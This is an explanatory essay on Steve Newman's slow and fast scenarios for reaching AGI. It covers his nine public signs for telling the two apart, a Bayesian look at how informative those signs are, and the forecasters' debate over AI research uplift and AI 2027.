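# Steve Newman's signs for telling a fast path to AGI from a slow one

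## What are Newman's slow and fast scenarios?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. Experts disagree widely about when it will arrive, which complicates almost every question of AI policy because it is hard to plan for an event that may be three years away or thirty. To make the dispute easier to settle, Newman (2025) described the slowest and fastest courses of AI progress that he could defend, and used the differences between them to list signs that the public could watch for. He published the essay, *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, on his blog on 6 January 2025. He also posted a lightly edited copy, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, on the forum LessWrong, where he replied to readers.

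Steve Newman is a software engineer who co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, and later founded Scalyr, which the security company SentinelOne bought in 2021. He now chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank. In the LessWrong comments, he said he had 35 years of experience as a software engineer and "precisely zero experience working on AI", which is a real limitation of the essay. He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI development, and he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see the answer.

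Newman was writing at a time of excitement about AI. OpenAI had released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024. Three months later it announced o1's successor, o3, without confirming a public release date, as Goldman (2024) reported. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, o3 had reached a rating of 2727, according to Quartz, against 2665 for OpenAI's own chief scientist. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) noted that AI had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent on its puzzle test, which people find easy, and that everyone's intuitions would now need updating. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recalls that a belief that AGI was close swept the AI world. Newman thought most of the old reasons for doubt still applied: AI had made no obvious progress on long-term memory, and language models had yet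 to do anything of major consequence outside tests.

### The terms

Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans at more than 95 percent of economic activity, including any new jobs created in the future. A system that can do a job but costs more than the person doing it does not count. He chose this threshold because he thought world-changing effects, good and bad, might begin at about that point.

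A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. Developers teach it to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes and to try another approach when the current one was failing. On a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 percent, while the older GPT-4o averaged 12. When people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language.

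Newman builds on that unevenness. An exam question is an encapsulated task, meaning that it comes with all the information needed and a marker can check the answer as right or wrong. Most jobs contain few tasks like that. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, Newman, posting as snewman, offered his own youth as an example. He had twice won silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had been programming for nearly ten years, yet he would have been little use to an engineering team because he had no idea how to plan a project, organise a large body of code or work out the intent behind a badly written specification. An agent, here, is an AI system that can take on this looser kind of work. It pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools and finding information as it goes.

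### The slow scenario

Newman's slow scenario is the slowest course he could make a good argument for, leaving aside catastrophes such as war and any deliberate pause. Training ever larger models on ever more data, the method that drove progress from 2018 to 2023, stalls because good data becomes too hard to find and bigger models become too expensive. Developers release a larger generation of models in 2025 or 2026 that knows more about the world than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023. But the improvement is smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and perhaps even smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

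Reasoning models keep improving on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, which measures how well AI does AI research and development. But the gains stay within encapsulated tasks, because the training method works poorly when there is no easy way to grade an answer. Even on encapsulated tasks, the models are unreliable. Newman cites an acquaintance who wanted a short program to fetch random files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and have an OpenAI model label which of them were licensed. Both o1 and Google's Gemini failed badly. Newman offers this only as an example, and one anecdote is thin support for a claim about the coming decade. Problems that take a person more than a few hours are harder still, because the range of possible steps is vast and choosing among them takes strategy and taste. Nobody yet knows how to train those skills into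 a model, or how to give models fine-grained access to the particulars of the world.

Agents have the same gaps. The industry declares 2025 the Year of the Agent, but the results are mostly poor. Agents cannot find the information they need, lose their way between subtasks, misjudge when to change the plan and fall for scams. Newman compares the slogan to the "Year of the LAN" (local office network), which people proclaimed through most of the 1980s and into the 1990s. In his scenario, pundits are still promising the Year of the Agent well past 2030.

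Getting beyond these limits takes what Newman calls breakthroughs, new techniques on the scale of reasoning models or the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He admitted that he never defined the word more precisely. In the slow scenario, one breakthrough arrives every few years.

It may seem odd that a machine could outdo most mathematicians on a test and still leave the economy much as it was. The explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

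1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Newman imagines handing half of his work to an AI that makes him ten times more productive at that half. With *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 10, the denominator is 0.5 + 0.05, and he finishes the whole job 1.82 times as fast. If the AI makes him a thousand times more productive at its half, the overall speedup is still only 1.998, because the other half takes as long as before. Increasing the AI's share of the work helps far more than increasing its speed. If the AI's share is 90 percent, a tenfold gain on that part speeds up the whole job 5.3 times, and a thousandfold gain speeds it up 9.9 times. So the productivity of a mathematician or an engineer depends less on how good AI becomes at encapsulated problems than on how much of the job consists of them.

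The law applies both across the economy and inside the AI companies. In the wider economy, people get better at separating out checkable pieces of their work and giving them to AI. This brings real savings, though inertia, regulation and entrenched interests slow the spread. The AI companies have few such barriers, but AI still makes the researchers looking for the next breakthrough only about twice as fast. Newman does not derive this figure. By the formula, a company would get this speedup if AI took over about 56 percent of the work and did it ten times faster, leaving the conceptual advances to people.

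Newman adds that models' outdated knowledge could be a smaller obstacle to progress. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT's built-in knowledge stopped at October 2023, so it included none of the past year's AI research. The model could look up a new training algorithm and summarise it, but Newman expected it to struggle to write code with the algorithm because it had seen no examples in training. Investors may also become less enthusiastic, enough to cause a temporary pullback and end the exponential growth in budgets.

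Newman's slow scenario runs to 2035, as far ahead as he was willing to look, and is slow only by the standards of early 2025. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. It has disrupted some large companies and job markets, and it can do things that would have seemed almost unimaginable in 2020. The overall structure of society is intact, and people still have time to make sure that AI turns out well.

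### The fast scenario

Newman's fast scenario is the fastest one he could describe "with a straight face". He built it by asking what it would take to remove the obstacles in the slow scenario.

Despite the shortage of data, developers can still find some in video and in work they commission from people, enough to patch the areas where models are weak. They get far more from synthetic data, which machines generate. Early attempts to use it ran into "model collapse", where models get worse when trained on other models' output, but Newman took the success of o1 and o3 as a sign that researchers had solved this problem. A company with enough computing power can then make all the data it needs.

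Computing power comes to replace talent as well. AI tools help the engineers who build the systems for generating data and training models, and the gains compound quickly because this work is some of the easiest for AI to do. Before long, computing power is the only input that progress strictly requires. When AI rather than people supplies most of the new ideas, the field has entered recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Electricity is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because the many chips needed to generate data and run experiments in parallel don't have to be in one place. Companies can build data centres of any size wherever they find power.

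Newman calls the time before that point an "awkward intermediate period". AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding tasks, but still poor at much else, including parts of AI research such as deciding what to work on. The companies proceed by trial and error, but very quickly. AI tools design, run and evaluate most of each experiment, more efficient algorithms let researchers run many more experiments, and AI assistants help suggest ideas and coordinate the work. Human creativity is still the bottleneck, so Amdahl's law still applies. The field advances because of the large number of experiments, some of which lead to discoveries that nobody was looking for.

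The main difference between the two scenarios is how long AI does very well on checkable problems but disappoints elsewhere. In the slow scenario, this period has not ended by 2035, while in the fast one, companies push through it in a few years. An observer in the middle of it could easily mistake one scenario for the other.

Investment continues in the meantime, driven by competition between companies and later between the United States and China, and governments eventually contribute funding too. Better data and training methods make models more capable while their size stays the same or shrinks, so they remain cheap enough to use in large numbers for research. Models also learn to think productively for long stretches, so developers rarely have to resort to the expensive method of running a task a thousand times and keeping the best result.

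Even so, the fast scenario needs several breakthroughs. Newman expects one of them to give models access to what he calls knowledge in the world, which includes writing and revising notes and to-do lists during a complicated task. Another would let models learn continuously, improving from experience after training ends. He pictures an AI that gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches, and one that makes headway on a hard problem after working on it for days. The last step is the most doubtful. In it, AI learns to handle messy problems that can't be separated from their context. Newman had "no clear idea" how that could happen quickly, and included it because the scenario fails without it. Some months later, around the launch of GPT-5, he wrote in *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* that AI might lack memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight, but that each of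 these was debatable and he still did not know what was missing.

With these advances, agents become truly useful. Their record in 2025 is mixed, but 2026 really is the Year of the Agent, at home and at work. In the following years, people use agents for more tasks and rely on them more heavily, in AI development as much as in other fields.

### Where the 2028 date comes from

Newman found it hard to estimate how soon all this might produce AGI. He based his estimate on the 22 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and the rumoured release of o3 in January 2025. He considered whether unreleased models might distort the comparison, but decided that OpenAI probably had about as much in reserve at the end of that period as at the start. Newman counted one major breakthrough in those 22 months, the use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought that the models themselves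 had generated. AGI would take several more, so he reasoned that it should need at least twice as long, and 44 months from January 2025 is September 2028.

The doubling is a generous allowance. At one breakthrough every 22 months, three would take until July 2030, so a date in 2028 already supposes that they start to come faster. Newman saw reasons why they might, such as larger budgets and help from AI, and reasons why they might not: the industry had used up its easy supplies of data, chips and engineers, its systems were growing more complex, and the research was heading into territory that people understood poorly. Weighing these together, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 even in the fast scenario, unless more or less all of the following happened as well:

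- Researchers get lucky, and within about two years make several major advances that nobody expected, each at least as important as the one behind o1. Even that might not be enough unless the advances deal with continuous learning, messy real-world tasks and long-range planning on problems with no clear right answer.
- Threshold effects appear, so that small improvements in training bring sudden large ones in planning, in resistance to trickery and in other key abilities.
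- Algorithms go on becoming more efficient at an extreme pace. Chip production can grow only so much in a few years, and an AI that replaces most human work has to run on a huge scale.

Newman meant the two scenarios as bounds and gave neither a probability. He called the slow one a lower bound on progress and told a commenter he had meant it to lean pessimistic. When readers objected to his dates and his count of breakthroughs, he agreed that he was "handwaving" on both and invited someone better qualified to work them out properly. He cared more about the changes in ability that separate the two scenarios, and hoped people would watch for those and talk a little less about benchmark scores.

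## Which signs did Newman say to watch, and why?

Newman considered uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI development, the most important sign. It is about two in his slow scenario and far more in his fast one. Outsiders may be unable to see uplift, so in *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* he set it aside and listed nine developments that the general public should be able to observe if AGI is close.

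Each sign tests for an obstacle that holds back progress in the slow scenario. For several signs, Newman described only the fast outcome, so readers have to infer the slow outcome from the slow scenario.

### The nine public signs

Newman looked first for progress in reasoning models that was real, lasting and broad. On a fast path, o3 would consistently impress the public in a way that o1 had not, it would do as well at everyday mathematics and coding as its test scores suggested, and at least one more major step would follow in 2025. That step might bring "unambiguously superhuman" scores on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. By this he meant scores better, on average, than if an elite specialist in the relevant field had tackled each problem. On a slow path, people would report mixed experiences with o3, the FrontierMath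 result would look weaker once the details came out, and little would change during 2025. Newman would conclude from this that fundamental abilities had not advanced much since GPT-4.

Newman added a condition that matters more than the scores, which is that developers have to extend the training methods that work for mathematics and code to tasks without clear right answers, because in the slow scenario the gains never get beyond encapsulated tasks. Performance on open-ended tasks is hard to measure, and Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how Newman could know that o1 was no better at them. Newman cited the many people who thought o1 wrote no better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's statement that the gains were mainly in mathematics, science and coding, and a vague memory of some benchmark results. As a counterexample, he mentioned that the policy analyst Dean Ball had admired an o1-pro answer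 about Beethoven's music and the development of the piano, but he observed that one can find anecdotes for almost any claim about AI.

The next sign is progress on work that does not fit in a chat window. Newman's example is the request "draft our next marketing campaign". To do this, an AI would have to search the company's internal files for details of the product, the target audience, the brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns. In the fast scenario, AI gets better at finding this information itself. In the slow one, people still have to provide it, because models lack fine-grained access to knowledge in the world. In *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, Newman later compared current models to employees who never get past their first hour in a new job, when they don't yet know where to find anything.

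Newman also expected AI on a fast path to become more robust. It would make fewer silly mistakes and be harder to fool through "jailbreaking" (getting a model to break its developer's rules) or "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material the model reads). He thought this would largely be a by-product of better reasoning and a better grasp of context, perhaps with some help from synthetic training data about tricks. In the slow scenario, irrelevant details still distract models and scams still work on them.

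Newman's sign of a fast path for agents is that people adopt them widely and use them in open settings, such as the public internet or at least a company's own network. The agents have to plan coherently, and change their plans when necessary, on tasks that grow to several hours and seem likely to reach months. They also have to handle subtasks with no clear right answer, and resist trickery well enough that it doesn't hold back adoption. No new barrier should appear as the tasks get longer. On the slow path, the Year of the Agent brings mostly poor results, because agents lack the strategy and taste to choose among so many possible steps.

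Newman later explained why a task's length alone could be a barrier. Developers let a model attempt a practice task and then adjust it according to whether it succeeded, which yields roughly one bit of information per attempt. This works when a task takes seconds or minutes, but a month-long project would yield one bit a month. Dividing the project into short pieces only partly solves the problem. A programmer who finishes one piece usually understands the rest of the project a little better, but an agent that discards its memory after each piece has to start again.

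Newman listed the use of AI for long tasks as a separate sign. On a fast path, users would give AI systems of any kind progressively longer jobs and find the results worth the wait and the cost. An impressive demonstration would not be enough. If people still used AI mainly for short requests, that would suggest it could not yet solve problems that take a person more than a few hours.

Newman's signs of a fast path also include AI spreading beyond early adopters, the people willing to rearrange their work to use it. In the fast scenario, AI adapts to the job as a new employee would. In the slow one, users have to pick out the encapsulated tasks themselves, and by Amdahl's law the rest of the job limits what they gain. Of the signs on the list, this one comes closest to letting outsiders see uplift. Newman acknowledged that AI companies are full of early adopters and so could benefit well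 before everyone else. He still thought the sign useful, because an AI flexible enough for ordinary workplaces would probably also be flexible enough to speed up all parts of AI research.

The seventh sign concerns scaling. Throughout 2024, new models got smaller without losing ability. Newman wanted to see a model that was larger than its contemporaries (though not necessarily larger than GPT-4), used more kinds of training data, and was much better in many areas at once. The improvement should match the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, or even from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and preferably come before the end of 2025. He considered the step from GPT-4o to o1 too narrow to count. In the slow scenario, good data is too scarce and large models are too expensive for an improvement of that size.

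In the fast scenario, spending on data centres should also keep growing by a similar factor each year, while in the slow scenario investors may pull back. Newman thought the figure useful as a measure of the resources available and a clue to how confident the biggest companies were in private.

The last sign is unexpected breakthroughs. Newman thought that for AGI to arrive within three or four years, the field would need at least one breakthrough a year on a par with reasoning models. It would probably need breakthroughs in continuous learning and in access to knowledge in the world. In the slow scenario, a breakthrough arrives every few years.

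### How to read the signs

Newman said that if AGI is only a few years away, there should be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Each year should also bring at least one major breakthrough, by which he meant a fundamentally new technique and not just an impressive new model. He added in a footnote that gradual improvement could also count as a breakthrough, since it might cross an unnoticed threshold and produce a dramatic change in ability.

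The signs are better for ruling out the fast scenario than for confirming it. Newman presented them as requirements for a short timeline, and wrote that slow and unreliable progress on several of them would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. He did not claim that AGI must be close if all of them appear. He also didn't say what to conclude from a mixed result, which is likely because the truth could lie anywhere between the two scenarios.

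Newman made two qualifications. First, AI might fall short in one or two respects but make up for it with superhuman strengths, such as its speed, breadth of knowledge or ability to attempt a problem a thousand times. Second, inertia, regulation and entrenched interests could delay adoption without delaying AGI, provided they did not seriously obstruct AI development itself. Adoption might then lag until AI became so capable that people had strong reasons to find a way around the barriers. However, Newman thought that if inertia in particular was holding AI back, AI might still not be very flexible, which would point to the slow scenario.

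Both qualifications are reasonable, but they make the fast scenario harder to refute. Three of the nine signs depend on adoption: agents, long tasks and use beyond early adopters. Someone determined to defend the fast scenario could excuse five failures, blaming these three on inertia or regulation and dismissing two others as involving abilities that AI can do without.

### How well the signs can separate the scenarios

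A sign is useful to the extent that it is more likely in one scenario than in the other. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency experimented with measuring this. They multiplied the existing odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, news that they have moved there doubles the odds of war.

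Newman gave no probabilities for his signs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader choosing between the two scenarios gives the fast one a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a superhuman score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 is 95 percent likely in the fast scenario and 85 percent likely in the slow one, where reasoning models also keep improving on such tests. Seeing that score would multiply her odds by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and raise her estimate from 20 to only 22 percent. Suppose she also thinks a model capable of continuous learning is 60 percent likely in the fast scenario and 10 percent likely in the slow one. Seeing such a model would multiply her original odds by 6 and raise her estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

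She can learn more from the absence of an expected sign than from its presence. If no model reached a superhuman score on FrontierMath, the ratio would be 0.05/0.15, and her estimate would fall from 20 to about 8 percent. But by her own numbers, that has only a 13 percent chance of happening, so she should not expect to learn much from watching the benchmark.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a measure of this kind called the "value of information", which reflects both how far an event would change a forecaster's mind and how likely the event is. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 highly skilled general forecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions with objective criteria. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done any of several specified things to a country's people, such as restricting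 the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for at least three months. When eight skilled forecasters rated a selection of the questions, those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The sample was small, and the questions were about extinction rather than the arrival of AGI. The method also took a lot of work, which helps explain why Newman's list of signs is less exact.

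Some of Newman's signs take more judgement to assess than others. The table lists what an observer could measure for each sign and how far the slow scenario would produce the same result.

| Sign | What an observer could measure | What the slow scenario would also produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Test scores; one more major step in 2025 | Rising scores, but little gain on tasks without clear answers |
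| Work outside the chat window | No stated measure | Success when people collect the material first |
| Robustness | No stated measure | Little improvement |
| Agents | Coherent work lasting several hours | Many products, with mostly poor results |
| Long tasks | Growing task length, with no target | Little use beyond short tasks |
| Beyond early adopters | No stated measure | Gradual, uneven adoption |
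| Larger model | A leap like GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by the end of 2025 | A larger model with a smaller improvement |
| Data-centre spending | Growth by a similar factor each year | Growth until investors pull back |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year | One every few years |

The signs that are easiest to measure, such as test scores and companies' capital spending, tend to be the worst at separating the scenarios, because both could rise for years in the slow scenario. Data-centre spending is also a weak sign because it is both a symptom and a cause of progress, and Zlotnick pointed out in a different setting that analysts need to handle these two kinds of evidence differently. The spending may reflect what companies know about their unreleased models, but it also pays for progress that might not otherwise happen, and it could reflect only a fear of falling behind competitors.

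Better evidence would come from progress on tasks without clear answers, agents that stay on course for hours, and continuous learning, but judging these depends heavily on impressions. Newman's test for o3 was whether it "consistently wows people", and he didn't say how much adoption would count as "widespread". Zlotnick warned that an analyst's existing opinion of a hypothesis affects which reports he believes. Someone who already expects AGI soon may likewise dismiss an agent's failure as temporary, and a sceptic may dismiss its success as luck.

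The signs also overlap. An agent that can't find information will fail at the marketing campaign, at long tasks and in most ordinary workplaces. Newman also made resistance to trickery both a separate sign and part of the test for agents. In the comments on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one reader listed four things that AI seemed stubbornly bad at: innovation, reliability, unfamiliar problems and making good use of extra time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, replied that at least two were probably cases of a single weakness, the inability to work independently for long. The reader agreed that all four probably had a common cause.

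If they are right, counting each sign separately overstates the evidence. Suppose three signs each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the estimate of the reader in the earlier example from 20 percent to 87 percent. If a single improvement produces all three, the second and third add no evidence, and her estimate should rise only to 43 percent. Newman's demand for progress on nearly every sign is therefore less strict than it sounds, because one advance could satisfy four or five of them at once.

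Newman nevertheless preferred a list of separate abilities to a single trend line. He thought people too often treated AI's ability as one quantity, as if they could predict when AGI would arrive by measuring how fast that quantity was rising. He had earlier imagined a robot that matches human champions at skiing, then at tennis, gymnastics and swimming. It seems about to master every Olympic sport, but the rising count of sports doesn't show that it has never played a team sport or a contact sport.

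In *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, Newman pointed out that benchmarks also supply neater information than real work does and mark the result only as correct or incorrect. A program can pass its tests and still be needlessly long, or repeat code that exists elsewhere in the project. Those faults don't affect the score, but they accumulate over months as other people and AI systems build on the code.

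## What did forecasters dispute?

The readers who replied to Newman on LessWrong focused mostly on uplift, the question he had set aside. Some thought AI well short of AGI could speed up AI research so much that the missing abilities on his list would follow quickly. If so, the fast scenario could be under way before most of the public signs appeared.

### Does a tenfold gain in research labour need AGI?

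In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked Newman to imagine an AI that does most of a research engineer's job at a company such as OpenAI, making the company's researchers as productive as they would be if they worked ten times faster without advanced AI. Greenblatt put the chance of this by January 2027 at about 20 percent, or 25 percent allowing some time for staff to adopt the system. He thought developers could probably reach this point by scaling up existing methods, and asked whether such an AI would change Newman's view of AGI by 2030.

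Newman said it would, because he thought a tenfold gain would require something close to AGI. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 90 percent of what the researchers do. The last few percent would include tasks that depend on taste and unwritten knowledge. Newman said that if AI still far from AGI produced the gain, he would be "very confused" and would probably expect AGI sooner.

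Greenblatt rejected the 90 percent figure because researchers can change what they work on. Suppose they divide their time equally between two lines of research, and AI makes one line 30 times faster but doesn't help with the other. If the company needs equal progress on both, the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30), or 1.94. But if progress on either line is equally useful, everyone can move to the faster one and the gain approaches 30. Even if half their time still goes to the slower line, total output is 15.5 times as high. Diminishing returns would lower these figures, and Greenblatt expected such shifts to make only about a twofold difference in practice.

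So Newman's 90 percent requirement applies only where each part of the work depends on the others. Nobody in the discussion knew how much of AI research is like that.

They also disagreed about how useful cheap labour is. Greenblatt compared the AI to nearly free junior staff who work ten times faster, around the clock. Newman replied that managing junior programmers had sometimes taken him more effort than doing the job himself, and he doubted he had ever led a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone. Greenblatt thought AI would avoid some of these problems, since a company could train one copy for a month and then duplicate it. He also estimated that a week's work might involve fewer than 20,000 lines of code, at about ten tokens (fragments of text) a line. Even with a similar amount of reading, that would fit easily into a model that can take in a million tokens at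 once, though he was unsure that models could use so much text as well as people use their memories.

### Computing power and research taste

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that even very good AI engineers would at most double the pace. Ruthenis argued that AI companies are short of computing power and research taste, and cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's claim that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments". If engineers were the bottleneck, the companies could hire more of them. AI engineers, unlike human ones, would also use some of the scarce computing power.

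On this view, running many more small experiments would not help much, because techniques that work on small models often fail on large ones, and vice versa. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought would probably have failed with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because it would almost never have reached a correct answer to reward. Techniques can also conflict. One may need the model's internal data in a certain form, while another stores it differently to save time. Ruthenis thought only senior researchers who understood the whole system could choose well among techniques and make them work together.

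One reader doubted the premise because, as they understood it, studies that ran old algorithms at modern scale and new algorithms at old scale had found that the newer ones performed better at both scales. Ruthenis replied that the advantage might still be much larger at full scale, where it is easier to tell a 5 percent improvement from an 80 percent one.

Greenblatt replied that he had claimed only ten times more labour, not ten times faster progress. Progress in algorithms depends on both labour and computing power, so a shortage of computing power could hold it back even if he was right. He believed that most of the labour was engineering, and that people experienced in the work rated fast execution about as highly as taste. Engineers could also ease the shortage of computing power by making experiments use less of it.

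He then estimated the cost of AI staff. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each writing 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time at $15 per million tokens, would cost about $400,000 a year, which is comparable to a salary at an AI company. Another commenter pointed out that spending the same amount again on experiments would give each copy roughly one high-end chip to use while it waited for results. The company would have to decide whether many unreliable researchers with one chip each were better than a few excellent ones with tens of thousands. Greenblatt expected companies to spend at least five times as much on the experiments as on the AI running them. His estimate is a good answer to the worry that AI engineers would use up the research budget, but it doesn't show whether their experiments would be worth running.

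Nathan Helm-Burger, who has a background in neuroscience, largely agreed with Ruthenis about the companies' current approach but expected AI to find better approaches in neglected neuroscience and computer science research. Ruthenis objected that recognising a good idea in that literature takes the same taste. Helm-Burger had specific experiments in mind, and said that if they failed despite proper funding, a forecast of two to three years would become five to ten.

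### What would change either side's mind?

Ruthenis was also the reader who listed four things that AI seemed stubbornly bad at, including innovation and reliability. Ruthenis suggested that a language model finds the stored template closest to a problem and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a new mental model of the problem and keep correcting it. On this account, more training adds templates, so scores rise, but the language model still goes wrong on long or unfamiliar work.

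Kokotajlo thought that steady improvement would not be visible from outside until it passed a threshold. He imagined that GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at such skills, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Nobody would yet have seen an AI make a real innovation, even though each model was better than the last. This is a problem for several of Newman's signs, because an ability that is improving but not yet useful looks much like one that is not improving.

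Kokotajlo asked for a feat that would change Ruthenis's mind if AI achieved it in 2025. Ruthenis suggested inventing a new field of science, even a minor one. Kokotajlo objected that once AI could do that, little time would be left to act, and he proposed earlier tests. In one, Kokotajlo, who is not a programmer, would describe experiments or websites to AI agents, which would build them as quickly and as well as a competent professional could. In another, an agent would carry out one of his research plans with only a 20-minute conversation each day. Ruthenis thought success on the research plan would be some evidence that AI could speed up AI research, but that an AI with a large enough stock of templates might still be able to complete a project of fixed length.

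Ruthenis then proposed a more general test with three conditions:

- The difficulty of the research problems a model can solve keeps rising, more or less without limit, as it thinks for longer.
- Longer thinking helps much more than running many attempts side by side.
- The amount of human supervision stays constant or grows very slowly.

Kokotajlo asked whether Ruthenis would be persuaded if a model solved hard mathematics problems only after a billion tokens of reasoning. Ruthenis said no, unless the reasoning showed real strategy, because a model could solve them by generating proofs and checking them until one worked. Ruthenis thought a better test would be whether a model could do many more tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI works independently, with a billion tokens than with a million. Kokotajlo expected to see something like that before AGI.

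This was the most useful result of the discussion, because two people who disagreed both thought the same observation would be informative. It is also more precise than Newman's sign for long tasks, which a model could meet by brute repetition. Ruthenis warned that the sceptical view could be disproved quickly, for example if agents replaced many experienced programmers in 2025 or 2026, but could gain support only gradually, with each year that nothing like this happened. Newman said his impression was closer to Ruthenis's.

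### Were the scenarios set at the right speed?

Kokotajlo liked Newman's approach but thought the fast scenario more likely than the slow one. He counted a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models at least every five years or so, and asked why overcoming the limits of current AI should then take until after 2035. A commenter with a looser standard listed seven in about ten years:

- residual connections, which make very deep networks trainable (around 2015)
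- transformers (2017)
- learning from human feedback and modern policy-gradient methods (around 2017)
- the idea that scale alone brings large gains (2016 to 2020)
- chain of thought (2022)
- very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2023 to 2024)
- reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024)

That is about one breakthrough every year and a half, not far below the one a year that Newman took as a sign of a fast path. If the list is fair, this sign is weak, because the field came close to that rate for a decade without reaching AGI. Newman declined to defend his count.

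Another reader questioned whether counting breakthroughs made sense. Scaling up one method gave ChatGPT grammar, word meaning, logical inference and knowledge of the world. A specialist in language software in 2015 might have expected each of these to need a separate advance, and so thought ChatGPT was decades away. Reinforcement learning might likewise produce planning, note-taking and tool use without a separate breakthrough for each. The reader doubted that it would, because reinforcement learning had not yet succeeded so widely.

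Some commenters disputed the timing of Newman's scenarios. One thought his slow scenario was the middle one and his fast scenario would take closer to 20 years than four, citing self-driving cars as a narrow kind of agent that had taken far longer than people expected. Another considered the fast scenario average, and described a faster one with AGI by late 2025 and indisputably superhuman AI in 2026. This commenter believed that AI had already overtaken the average adult in almost every respect. Newman replied that the average adult can plan a weekend away, and asked whether the commenter had handed over 90 percent of their computer work to AI. The commenter said they had not, but that they would not have trusted a person of average ability with it either.

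### Signs that readers proposed

One reader suggested comparing the share prices of Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft with the rest of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. Share prices combine many clues that are hard to observe directly, and they are easy to bet on. But they depend on expected profits, which could also rise a lot in the slow scenario. The reader also conceded that markets might behave strangely if people thought AGI would make wealth matter less.

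The commenter who thought both scenarios too fast proposed measuring how long an idea takes to get from first publication to a good finished product. If AI were speeding up research, it could test and combine published ideas almost at once, and the delay would shrink. This sign measures uplift more directly than anything on Newman's list, though it misses ideas that companies never publish. The same commenter suggested checking whether each advance improved many abilities or only a few.

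A reader who had studied slow scenarios in 2023, using the chip industry as a guide, offered another list of signs. In that reader's slow scenarios, researchers learn mostly from the largest and most expensive projects. Models that improve continuously while people use them, instead of in separate training runs, would be evidence against those scenarios. Both points are directly relevant to the dispute between Greenblatt and Ruthenis.

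### The argument over AI 2027

In spring 2025, Newman returned to the subject in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress by Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a research group. Newman called it the best-researched case for short timelines. Its forecast first estimates how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI's help, then how much AI would speed them up.

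| Milestone | Human-only time from the previous milestone | Speedup of AI research once reached |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 to 75 months | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence, far better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 2,000 times |

The result depends almost entirely on the last column. The three steps after the superhuman coder add up to about 117 years of human work. If each step stays at the speed reached at its start, all three take about 22 months in total.

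Newman objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. For a speedup of 2,000 times, no more than 0.05 percent of it could remain at human speed. He imagined 200 activities in AI development, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI could not speed up ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work would stay at human speed, and the overall speedup could not exceed 100 times. The forecast had argued that AI could compensate by choosing much better experiments, but Newman expected that skill to come late.

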